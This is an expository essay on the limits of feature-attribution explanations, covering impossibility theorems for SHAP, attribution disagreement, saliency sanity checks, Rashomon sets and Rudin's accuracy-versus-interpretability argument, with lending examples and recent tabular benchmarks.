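The shape of the curves also affects how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason, because a program has to compute the highest and lowest points of each curve. This is easy for splines and for features with few values, but hard if each curve is a neural network or a large set of trees and its feature can take any value in a wide range. Dividing each feature's range into a limited number of intervals, a common step in training explainable boosting machines, makes this easy again. The plots might look almost the same in the easy and hard cases.

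### Computing time and human understanding

Barceló and colleagues tested whether computational complexity matches common beliefs about which models are interpretable, without claiming that it is the right definition of interpretability. They found that it partly does. Trees rank above neural networks on every question they studied, and linear classifiers rank above networks on most. Neither trees nor linear classifiers rank above the other overall, because each is easier to explain on some questions. This supports Räz's view that the two are interpretable in different ways, although he reached it by considering how people grasp the models.

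The measure applies to programs, and a task that is easy for a program can be impossible for a person. A program can almost instantly find the smallest sufficient reasons for the classifier with 500 features and a threshold of 250, but each of them contains 250 features. Conversely, finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard for trees in general, but a tree with five features has only 32 subsets, which a patient person could check. Complexity classes describe how the computation needed in the worst case grows as models become larger, but people can keep only small models in mind.

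The worst case may also be rare. Marques-Silva points out that programs routinely solve large instances of problems that are hard in theory. His examples include SAT solvers, which search for values that satisfy a logical formula. Researchers use these solvers to compute sufficient reasons. Under the usual assumptions, the proofs show that no algorithm can be fast for every model, but they do not show that the model a bank uses will be difficult to analyze.

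None of these works tested whether people understand sufficient reasons. Izza and colleagues assume that shorter explanations are easier to understand, which is plausible for a single decision. A shorter reason also covers more cases. In "a or b", the reason b = 1 applies to two of the four possible cases, while the path "a = 0 and b = 1" applies to only one. But sufficient reasons can be very numerous and can overlap, whereas the paths of a tree cover every case exactly once. If the lender refused an applicant for one of twenty warning signs, the applicant needs to know only that sign. An auditor who wants to know whom the lender refuses needs the whole rule, which is still short: the lender refuses anyone with at least one of the twenty signs.

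## What attribution scores fail to show about complex models

Someone who knows that a lender's model is linear can work out the whole formula from one applicant's scores. If the model is complex, the scores reveal much less and may not even show whether a higher income would help or hurt the applicant. More computing time does not solve this, because exact scores have the same problem.

### Identical scores, opposite behaviour

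Suppose two lenders use additive models that differ only in the curve for income. Five income levels are equally common among their applicants, and each curve adds these points:

| Income | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Lender B | 5 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 15 |

An applicant who earns 40,000 gets 20 points for income from either lender. That is 5 above the average, so the marginal SHAP score for income is +5 in both models, and the scores of the other features also match. But a raise to 50,000 would add 5 points at lender A and subtract 5 at lender B, and the applicant cannot tell from the scores which would happen.

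Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that every attribution method with two common properties has this problem. The first is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for some reference cases. The second is linearity, which means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. In such a model, a method with both properties must give income a score equal to the height of the income curve minus its average. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

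The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough to include some that behave one way near the applicant and differently far away, where some of the reference cases lie. Linear models can't do this, but neural networks easily can. Lender A, for example, could keep its points for incomes of 30,000 to 50,000 but raise those for 20,000 to 40 and those for 60,000 to 35. The average would rise to 25 and the applicant's income score would fall from +5 to −5, although the curve near the applicant's income would not change. Adjusting distant values in this way can produce very different scores for the same local behaviour.

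Suppose someone has to decide from the scores whether a raise would help, using any rule they like, including one with some randomness. Lenders A and B produce the same scores, so the rule must answer "yes" with the same probability p for both. It is right with probability p about lender A and 1 − p about lender B. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the person ignored the scores and tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better result across all the models in the class. They applied this proof to the tasks of finding a change that would reverse a decision and checking whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore.

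The theorem is a worst-case guarantee, and real models may be better behaved. If the lender has forced its income curve to rise everywhere, a raise can't hurt, whatever the scores are. But that answer comes from knowledge about the model, not from the attribution. The theorem also doesn't cover conditional SHAP, nor does it cover plain gradients, which are not complete. A gradient at 40,000 would distinguish smooth versions of the two curves, but it would be unreliable for predicting the effect of a large raise.

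### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task first and then running the model on the inputs that matter for it. To find out whether a raise to 50,000 would help, the lender only has to change the income and recompute the score. For a question about a whole range of inputs, such as whether a higher income helps however the applicant's savings and debts change, a program can test random points from that range. If the answer differs at more than 1% of the points in the range, 500 random tests have a less than 1% chance of missing every exception.

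Bilodeau and colleagues report that simply evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform many complex attribution methods once someone has defined the task. The number of evaluations depends on the task and the precision wanted, and they may take a lot of computation if the model is large. Someone also has to know what to ask. A loan applicant usually has no access to the model, so the lender would have to run the queries.

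Defenders of attribution can correctly reply that SHAP explains only how a prediction differs from the average, and that users who want to know about a raise should choose a different reference. If the reference is the same applicant with an income of 50,000, the income score is −5 at lender A and +5 at lender B, which answers the question about the raise. But this calculation is equivalent to querying the model directly, since it compares the model's outputs for the two incomes. Adding interaction scores would not help, because neither lender's model has interactions.

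### When an irrelevant feature gets the credit

Marques-Silva and several co-authors criticise Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one irreducible set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. All other features are irrelevant, because the relevant ones guarantee the prediction without them. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature more credit than a relevant one.

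*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no features, retold here as a lender's rule with the outputs multiplied by 40 to avoid fractions. Everyone with a permanent job scores 40. People without one score 60 if they have savings and −20 if they don't. For an applicant with both a job and savings, the job alone guarantees the score of 40, so the savings are irrelevant.

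If all four combinations are equally common, the expected scores are:

| What is known about the applicant | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 |
| Has a job | 40 |
| Has savings | 50 |
| Has both | 40 |

Learning about the job first raises the expected score by 10, and learning about it second lowers the expected score by 10, so the job's Shapley value is 0. Learning about the savings first adds 20, and learning about them second adds nothing, so their value is +10. The savings therefore get all the credit, even though the job determines the result.

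These scores are correct as averages, since in this model savings do raise the expected score of someone whose job status is unknown. The dummy axiom gives a feature a score of zero only if the feature never changes any expected value, which is a much stricter condition than being irrelevant to one applicant's result. So the objection shows that people shouldn't read the scores as each feature's importance for this applicant's result, as many do, but it doesn't show an error in Shapley's mathematics. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, quote a 2010 explanation of the method according to which a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. A reader could easily take this to rule out the savings score of +10.

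A different reference can make the scores match the model's logic. Compared with someone who has savings but no job, the applicant's savings get 0 and the job gets −20, which also shows that having the job lowers the applicant's total by 20 points. Compared with someone who has neither, however, the job gets 20 and the savings get 40, so savings, the irrelevant feature, again get the higher score. A person needs to know something about the model or the question they want to answer before they can pick the right reference.

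Interaction scores recover more information. In the lender's rule, they are +10 for the job, +20 for the savings and −20 for the pair. The job's score of 0 is therefore the sum of its own +10 and half of the pair's −20. A reader can also add the savings' +20 to the pair's −20 and see that savings make no difference on average once the job is known. Since savings have only two possible values, they make no difference at all in that case. For a feature with many values, an average of zero could still hide gains and losses. With many features, the reader would also have to combine a huge number of group scores.

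### How often it happens

Marques-Silva and Huang counted these problems in all 65,534 functions of four yes-or-no features that have a yes-or-no output and are not constant. Each function has 16 possible inputs, which makes about a million cases. They give both the number of functions with a problem in at least one case and the number of cases affected. As percentages, these are:

| Problem | Functions | Cases |
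|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.9% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.9% | 0.2% |

"Larger" here means larger in absolute value. The figures for functions look worse than those for cases because a function counts if the problem occurs on even one of its 16 inputs. Most of these functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, so models trained on real data may have the problem more or less often. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can occur with any number of yes-or-no features, but leaves open which kinds of functions have it.

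The sign of a score does not reliably distinguish irrelevant features from relevant ones. In another example from Marques-Silva and Huang, a model outputs 1 only if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. If all four are 0, the output is 0, and the values of the last three features are enough to guarantee it. The irrelevant first feature still has the largest score, 0.172, because knowing that it is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The others score −0.120 each. The signs differ in this example, but in 55% of all the functions, an irrelevant feature's score has the same sign as a relevant feature's in at least one case.

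The problem also occurs in models without yes-or-no features. Létoffé and colleagues describe models with continuous inputs and outputs, including one whose output never jumps, in which the relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one does not. They conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings that rest on SHAP. That seems fair for studies that used the scores to say what determined individual predictions, but it goes too far as a general rule, because a study that used SHAP to describe average effects has not made this mistake.

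### Scores based on guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace the value function with one that assigns a set of features 1 if its values guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the applicant with a job and savings, the job then gets 1 and the savings get 0. In the four-feature example, the last three features get ⅓ each and the first gets 0. The same group had earlier proved that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

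The corrected scores can also rank relevant features. If the lender approves anyone with a permanent job, or with both savings and a guarantor, then for an applicant with all three, the job scores ⅔ and the other two score ⅙ each. Political scientists measure a voter's power in much the same way, by how often the voter turns a losing group into a winning one.

The new value function removes the logical objection, but the corrected scores always add up to 1 and are never negative, so they don't show how many points a feature adds or whether it helps or hurts. When the output is a number, the scores also depend on how similar someone decides two outputs must be to count as the same. If the lender treats scores within 25 points of each other as equal, then savings also guarantee the result, since people with savings score either 40 or 60. The job and the savings now get ½ each.

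Checking whether a set of values guarantees a prediction can be very slow for a complex model, so the group's program, nuSHAP, can check the set against a sample of cases instead. The set counts as sufficient if no case in the sample contradicts it, which is weaker than a guarantee about the model. If the sample is the training data and only one person in it is 5.879 feet tall, that height alone would count as sufficient, because nobody else in the sample has that height and could contradict it. A program would have to group heights into ranges to avoid this.

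Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They measured overlap with a score that is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top few features. The average score was 0.84 on the dataset with the closest match and about zero on MNIST. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools, although the best results hardly support that. Low overlap also does not show which ranking is more useful, because the two tools measure different things.

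### Disagreement between methods

Practitioners often compare several attribution methods and find that they disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 said they almost always use more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

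Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement between six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients. The gradient methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), gradient × input (which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value) and integrated gradients. The models predicted COMPAS risk categories from seven features, credit risk from twenty, the topics of news articles and the objects in photographs. Some of the six measures of agreement compare only the top features of two explanations, checking whether they are the same features, in the same positions or with the same signs. Another is rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

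- **COMPAS:** for a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations on multiple defendants.
- **News:** LIME's correlations with other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4. When the researchers compared the top 11 words, most pairs of methods had fewer than 10% of them in the same positions.
- **Photographs:** LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions of the image, had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

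Too few samples can't explain most of this disagreement. The researchers increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much, and for COMPAS they computed exact Shapley values from all 128 subsets of the features. *Order in the Court* (2021), an earlier study of language models, similarly found that in most cases none of the methods it compared agreed.

Part of the disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different quantities. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The plain gradient measures a rate of change, while integrated gradients measure a contribution compared with a baseline. The same difference appears in the three-weight formula from the beginning. Late payments rank first both by weight and by contribution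 to the refused applicant's score, but years in the job rank second by weight, while income ranks second by contribution. The rank correlation is only 0.5, even though everything about the formula is known.

This supports Sarpong and Commey's view that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is correct. But differences in what the methods measure may not explain all the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, and they suspect that each method approximates complex models badly in a different way. Different questions may also have more varied answers when the model is complex. Without a known correct answer, the correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

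Users still have to choose between explanations when they conflict. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, and a common reason for choosing one was that it better matched intuition. Choosing this way favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb and about a third had no way to resolve them.

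Researchers have proposed faithfulness metrics for choosing between attribution methods when they disagree, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* finds that these metrics conflict too. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree more. This changes the model, and agreement doesn't prove that an explanation answers the user's question. Shapley values and integrated gradients both gave 25 points to the applicant's permanent job, although losing that job would have lowered the score by 40. A single method can also give inconsistent results after retraining. In *Signal or noise?*, attribution maps for heart recordings had a correlation of only 0.52 between networks trained from different random starting points.

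### Saliency maps and random networks

A more basic question about saliency maps for images is whether they depend on what the network has learned. An edge detector can trace the outline of a bird without any network, so a saliency map that traces it can look convincing without reflecting anything the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, in all layers at once, cumulatively from the output layer backwards, or in a single layer at a time. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so it could not learn any real connection between images and labels. If the map hardly changes, it can't explain what the original network learned.

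*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that some popular methods failed the tests, including guided backpropagation, which passes the output back through the network but discards negative signals on the way, and Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on it. Both had done well on other measures of quality. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified did respond to random weights. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation with the original map fell almost to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

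Later work made the failures less clear-cut. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object and trained separate networks to label them by different objects. Guided backpropagation now passed, because it highlighted the object that determined the label and its maps differed from those for a random network. The result therefore depends on the images and the task as well as the method.

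The test has become a routine check for new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new image classifier, finds that random weights change the maps a great deal and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Passing the test doesn't establish this. A program that used the network's weights to generate random dots would pass too, because different weights would produce different dots. Integrated gradients also pass, although the impossibility theorem applies to them.

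*EIS IV A Spotlight on Feature Attribution Saliency* describes a stricter test, in which the cause of the network's answer is known. Casper and his colleagues trained networks to give a particular answer whenever an image contained a small pattern, called a trigger, and checked whether 16 attribution methods highlighted it. They measured the average difference between each method's map and a correct map that marked only the trigger. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but all except one almost always did worse than a blank map.

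This result is less damning than it sounds, because the measure is harsh. If the trigger covers 2% of the image, a blank map has an average error of 0.02. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but gives every other pixel a faint 0.05 has an error of 0.049, so it scores worse than the blank map, even though anyone looking at it would see the trigger at once. Casper acknowledges that such maps can be informative, but replies that a blank map is easy to beat, since highlighting a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else would be enough.

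Casper objects more broadly that attribution only shows which parts of a given input matter, so it can't show how a model will behave on very different inputs. He thinks people might learn as much by looking through test cases and the model's outputs. He knows of one clear exception, a 2022 project by Ziegler and colleagues, in which scores for individual words helped people find variants of a text that fooled a language classifier. But the work took a great deal of human effort and covered only texts close to the original.

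## Accuracy and stability when many models fit equally well

An explanation describes one model, but several different models usually fit a dataset about equally well. Suppose a lender with records of 1,000 past loans scores decision trees by their number of errors plus 10 points per leaf, with lower scores being better. The best tree has four leaves and makes 160 errors, for a score of 200. A tree with three leaves and 172 errors scores 202, and one with five leaves and 155 errors scores 205. If the lender accepts any score within 3% of the best, or up to 206, all three trees qualify, even if the first uses income and late payments and the others use savings and age.

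The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind that come this close to the best. If the set includes a small model, the lender can have parsimony with little loss of accuracy. If the models in the set rely on different features, the lender's choice among them is partly arbitrary, and so is any explanation of the chosen model, whether that explanation is a list of attributions or the model itself.

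### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's answer

The statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He introduced the term in a 2001 paper on the "two cultures" of statistics. One culture assumes a form for the process that generated the data, often a linear one, and draws conclusions from the fitted coefficients. The other only tries to predict well. Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue against the first culture, since two statisticians could fit different models that both pass the usual tests and reach different conclusions about nature. But he also thought that accuracy conflicts with simplicity, which he called the Occam dilemma: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability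 and a B for prediction.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that a large Rashomon effect makes the dilemma disappear. Her argument draws on work with Lesia Semenova, Ronald Parr and others, and goes roughly as follows:

1. Many outcomes are noisy, which means that the features do not determine them. Of two borrowers with identical records, one may repay and the other default.
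2. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so flexible models generalise worse to new cases.
3. The analyst therefore switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. Within that class, a larger fraction of the models are about equally good.
4. If there are very many good models, they probably include a whole "ball": one good model together with every function within some distance of it.
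5. If simpler functions can approximate the complex ones to within that distance, the ball contains a simple function. Everything in the ball is accurate, so the simple function is too.

Noise brings models' error rates closer together. Suppose a complicated rule captures the true pattern in the loans, and a simple rule disagrees with it on 5% of them. Without noise, their error rates are 0% and 5%. If chance reverses 40% of the outcomes, the complicated rule is wrong 40% of the time. The simple rule is wrong on 40% of the loans where the two agree and 60% of those where they disagree, or 41% overall. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to one, and in a test on 1,000 new loans the simple rule would do at least as well about one time in ten.

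The last step also requires simple functions that come close to the complex ones, so noise alone is not enough. If an outcome depends on whether an odd number of ten features are 1, no additive model without interactions approximates it, however noisy the data. Part of the disagreement is about which models count as simple. Rudin includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as a sparse additive model or an optimised tree, and suspects that Breiman was thinking only of linear models and CART's greedy trees.

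Rudin does not extend the argument to images and language, where very large networks dominate. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not random, so there is no noise to mask a simple model's mistakes, and the model would lose the full five points in the calculation above. This explanation works less well for language. The preceding words do not determine the next one, so predicting it is a noisy problem, yet large networks do it far better than small models. The other condition seems to fail for language, since nobody knows a short set of rules that comes close to what a large language model computes.

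Rudin's examples come from noisy problems. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, wrote in a comment on Breiman's paper that all his models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on test data. His additive scorecard slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception. From 2007 onwards, Rudin's team worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, and also found that boosting did no better than logistic regression. She considers such results the norm, but a few cases cannot establish that.

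### Accuracy in current comparisons

Tabular foundation models are a harder test of this view. Developers train such a model once, often on artificial tables. A user then gives it a table of labelled cases, and it predicts the labels of new cases without further training. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had made no noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that the company's model beat default XGBoost on every small or medium-sized classification dataset in the comparison. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the strongest version of its successor led every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets. A 200-point lead in Elo, a rating system from chess, corresponds to winning about three comparisons in four. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that by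 September 2026 the next version ranked first of 89 methods on TabArena and won 96% of comparisons against the best method that was not a foundation model.

These leads also cover interpretable models. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists explainable boosting machines and logistic regression among the methods TabArena runs on identical data splits. But Elo ratings and win rates reflect how often a model wins, not by how much. A model that is better by 0.001 on every dataset has a win rate of 100%, yet a lender might gladly give up that 0.001 for a model it can read.

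Two studies report scores for both explainable boosting machines and black boxes. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) used health-survey answers, with 88,413 people in the test data. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared models on 24 real datasets and 16 synthetic ones.

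| Data | Explainable boosting machine | Boosted trees | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health survey | 0.8430 | CatBoost 0.8439, XGBoost 0.8430 | Neural network 0.8432, TabICL (a foundation model) 0.8440 |
| 24 real datasets, mean AUC | 0.9080 | LightGBM 0.9094, XGBoost within 0.0001 of the boosting machine | |
| 16 synthetic datasets, mean AUC | 0.9350 | 0.9301 and 0.9295 | RuleFit (a rule-based model) 0.9289, compact model 0.9151 |

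In the health survey, the explainable boosting machine's score had an uncertainty of ±0.0019, larger than the gap between its score and any other in the table. The researchers had decided in advance that differences below 0.005 would not matter, and by that standard the explainable boosting machine was no worse than any competitor. Its largest difference from a competitor was a lead of 0.0042 (90% interval 0.0031 to 0.0053) over TabPFN v2, an early version that received only a sample of the training data. It also made predictions for the whole test set in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL needed 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

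Rudin's argument predicts this result for a noisy problem. However, it is only one problem, and the comparison used older foundation models. The current versions beat their predecessors on most datasets, so the gap may be larger now. Her statement that complex networks can't improve on noisy problems looks too strong given how regularly they now win, but the direct comparisons support her more practical claim that a readable model often loses very little accuracy.

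The 40-dataset comparison also shows that an accurate readable model need not be small. On the real datasets, the explainable boosting machines had an average complexity of 2,278 by the study's own count. The study's compact models trailed the three leaders by an average of 0.006 to 0.014 AUC, and one compact version did worse than the explainable boosting machine on 29 of the 40 datasets. Keeping a model small measurably reduced accuracy in this comparison, while restricting it to curves and heat maps had almost no effect.

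The foundation models' lead also depends on the new cases resembling the old ones. They may not when a lender makes predictions about next year's applicants, or when a hospital uses a model trained on other hospitals' patients. Prior Labs found that tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still outperformed TabPFN-3.5 on tests of this kind and on very large tables, although TabPFN-3.5 matched them on tables of up to 100,000 rows.

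Much of a foundation model's complexity may be unnecessary. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced half of the processing blocks in each of eight such models with a single linear map. The median loss over 171 datasets was at most 0.002 of AUC. When they kept only one block, the largest average loss, 0.128, was on a dataset in which a logical rule over the features determines the label. That fits Rudin's condition about noise, though a single dataset is weak support. The shortened networks were still far too large for anyone to read.

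### Equal accuracy with different workings

Equally accurate models can reach their predictions in different ways. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, examined three foundation models with average accuracies of 0.854, 0.860 and 0.864 on 49 datasets. TabPFNv2 and Mitra behave roughly as if they held a vote among the labelled cases most similar to the new one, while TabICLv2 behaves as if it compared the new case with an average case for each class. Accuracy fell by 33 points when the researchers applied TabICLv2's method to TabPFNv2's internal activations, and by 40 points when they did the reverse. An explanation faithful to one of these models would therefore be false of another, even though their benchmark accuracies are nearly equal.

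Equally accurate models can also give the same person different scores. In the health survey, the tree-based models' predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of the explainable boosting machine, but the foundation models' predictions correlated at only 0.83.

When models are equally accurate, developers can choose one for the explanations it allows. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) changes the last step of a foundation model so that every prediction is a weighted average of the labels of past cases. The modified model performed on par with existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A doctor using such a model could look up the past patients with the largest weights and judge whether they are comparable to the current one. This satisfies neither criterion, because the weights don't attribute the prediction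 to features, and the network that computes the similarity between patients is as large as before.

### Why no ranking of correlated features can satisfy everyone

Attribution runs into the Rashomon effect as soon as someone retrains the model. Suppose a lender's data include salary and bonus, which are strongly correlated. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on salary, and another run on the same data may produce an equally accurate model that relies mostly on bonus. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties that people want from a ranking of features by importance:

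- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair of features, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of integrated gradients.)

They proved that no ranking can have all three if, for any two correlated features, one model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. Suppose a ranking did have all three. Because it is complete, it puts either salary or bonus higher, say salary. Because it is stable, it also puts salary higher for the model that relies more on bonus. But a ranking faithful to that model must put bonus higher, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts bonus higher instead, the other model produces the same contradiction.

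The proof is short because it assumes that the two models disagree. Whether real training produces such pairs is a harder question. Caraker and colleagues use symmetry to argue that both models exist, provided that the symmetry is exact. If salary and bonus play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping these two inputs in any model that relies more on salary gives an equally accurate model that relies more on bonus. Caraker and colleagues also argue that ordinary training will reach both models, but they acknowledge that one step of this argument is informal.

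The theorem still allows a single model to be explained. A lender that trains one model and keeps it gets the same SHAP ranking every time it computes exact values. Problems arise when the lender retrains the model, or when someone reads the ranking as a fact about borrowers rather than about that model.

### The theorem and the bounds

Caraker and colleagues checked their work in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. Translating it into Lean exposed two contradictions in their original assumptions, which they repaired. The final version contains 305 theorems and lemmas. The core theorem assumes only that the models disagree. Many of the others depend on one or more of 16 axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean verifies that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but only experiments can show whether the axioms describe real training.

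Several axioms concern boosted trees. They state that the feature chosen first absorbs the signal it shares with its correlated partners, which leaves less for the partners to explain in later trees. If the correlation is ρ, the first feature should then appear in 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as each partner. The experiments in *The Attribution Impossibility* allow a comparison:

| Correlation | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
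|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted ratio | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Measured, one split per tree | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Measured, depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Measured, depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |

The prediction is good for weak correlations and trees with one split, but at a correlation of 0.95 it is at least about five times too high. Another axiom makes a feature's importance proportional to its number of splits, but in tests the ratio varied by 35% for one-split trees and by 66% for deeper ones. Caraker and colleagues describe these bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. None of the errors affects the core theorem.

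### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each, changing only the random seed, and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP score. For every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, they counted how many models ranked the pair in the less common order. They called a dataset unstable if more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) did so for at least one pair. By this measure, 52 of the 77 datasets were unstable (68%, 95% interval 56% to 77%).

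A dataset counts as unstable if even one pair of features is unstable, including a pair near the bottom of the ranking, so the figure does not mean that 68% of rankings are worthless. Datasets with more features have more pairs, and 93% of those with 20 or more features were unstable, compared with 35% of those with fewer than 20. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But chance can also inflate the figure. A pair that flips in only 5% of models in the long run has about an 8% chance of crossing the threshold, and a dataset may have hundreds of pairs.

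Correlated features make a ranking unstable only if they are also similarly important. In a dataset of breast tumours, the measurements "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance, and 48% of models reversed the pair's usual order. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable. The borrower's age and length of credit history, for example, have a correlation of 0.86, but age is about three times as important.

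The stability of SHAP rankings also depends on the type of model. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026) compared SHAP rankings between models trained on different parts of a financial dataset. For the top 20 features, the average rank correlation was above 0.85 for LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, but 0.62 for TabNet, a neural network.

Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models on them. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants who were denied, the main reason for the denial depended on which model was used.

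### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP score in every model, then averages these scores over the models. Salary and bonus get nearly the same score. DASH then uses a statistical test to check whether the remaining difference is large enough to report, and ranks the two features as tied if it isn't.

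The number of models required depends on how close the two features are. Let Δ be the average difference between their scores, and σ the amount by which this difference typically varies from model to model. To get the order right 95% of the time, the method needs about

2.71 × (σ/Δ)²

models. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the perimeter and area of the tumours, Δ is only 0.15 of σ, which requires about 120. In an experiment with artificial data, averaging 25 models reduced the share of reversals from 16–19% to 3–4%. This is a clear improvement, although short of the "below 1%" that the summary of *The Attribution Impossibility* promises for 25 models. The worst pair in the tumour data still changed order 30% of the time.

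An averaged ranking shows which features tend to matter for models trained on these data, and for that purpose a tie between salary and bonus is correct. But the applicant was refused by a single model, and if that model used the bonus and ignored the salary, the tie is wrong for that decision. A researcher who wants to learn about borrowers should prefer the average, while someone who has to account for a particular decision needs the scores of the model that made it.

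The lender could instead delete one of the two features before training. This makes the ranking stable, but it changes the model and may discard useful information. Someone also has to choose between salary and bonus by hand.

### Small models are arbitrary too

A training procedure that favours small models makes the same choice automatically. Suppose salary and bonus each predict repayment, and let r₁ and r₂ be their correlations with it, where r₁ is the larger. If all variables have the same spread, the lasso with penalty λ drops the second feature whenever

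r₂ − λ ≤ ρ × (r₁ − λ)

where ρ is again the correlation between the two features. With r₁ = 0.50 for salary, r₂ = 0.49 for bonus, λ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.96, the left side is 0.190 and the right side 0.192, so the lasso keeps salary and gives bonus a weight of exactly zero. In another sample of 1,000 borrowers, the two correlations could easily come out the other way round, and the lasso would then keep bonus and drop salary. Both formulas would predict about equally well, and a reader of either would conclude that only one kind of income matters.

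The lasso can keep more than one feature from a correlated group when the correlation is weak. If ρ is 0.5 in the example, the right side is only 0.10, and the lasso keeps both features. Caraker and colleagues' claim that it selects exactly one feature from every correlated group, however weak the correlation, is therefore too strong. The lasso's choice between features becomes arbitrary when they are nearly interchangeable, which is also when SHAP rankings are least stable.

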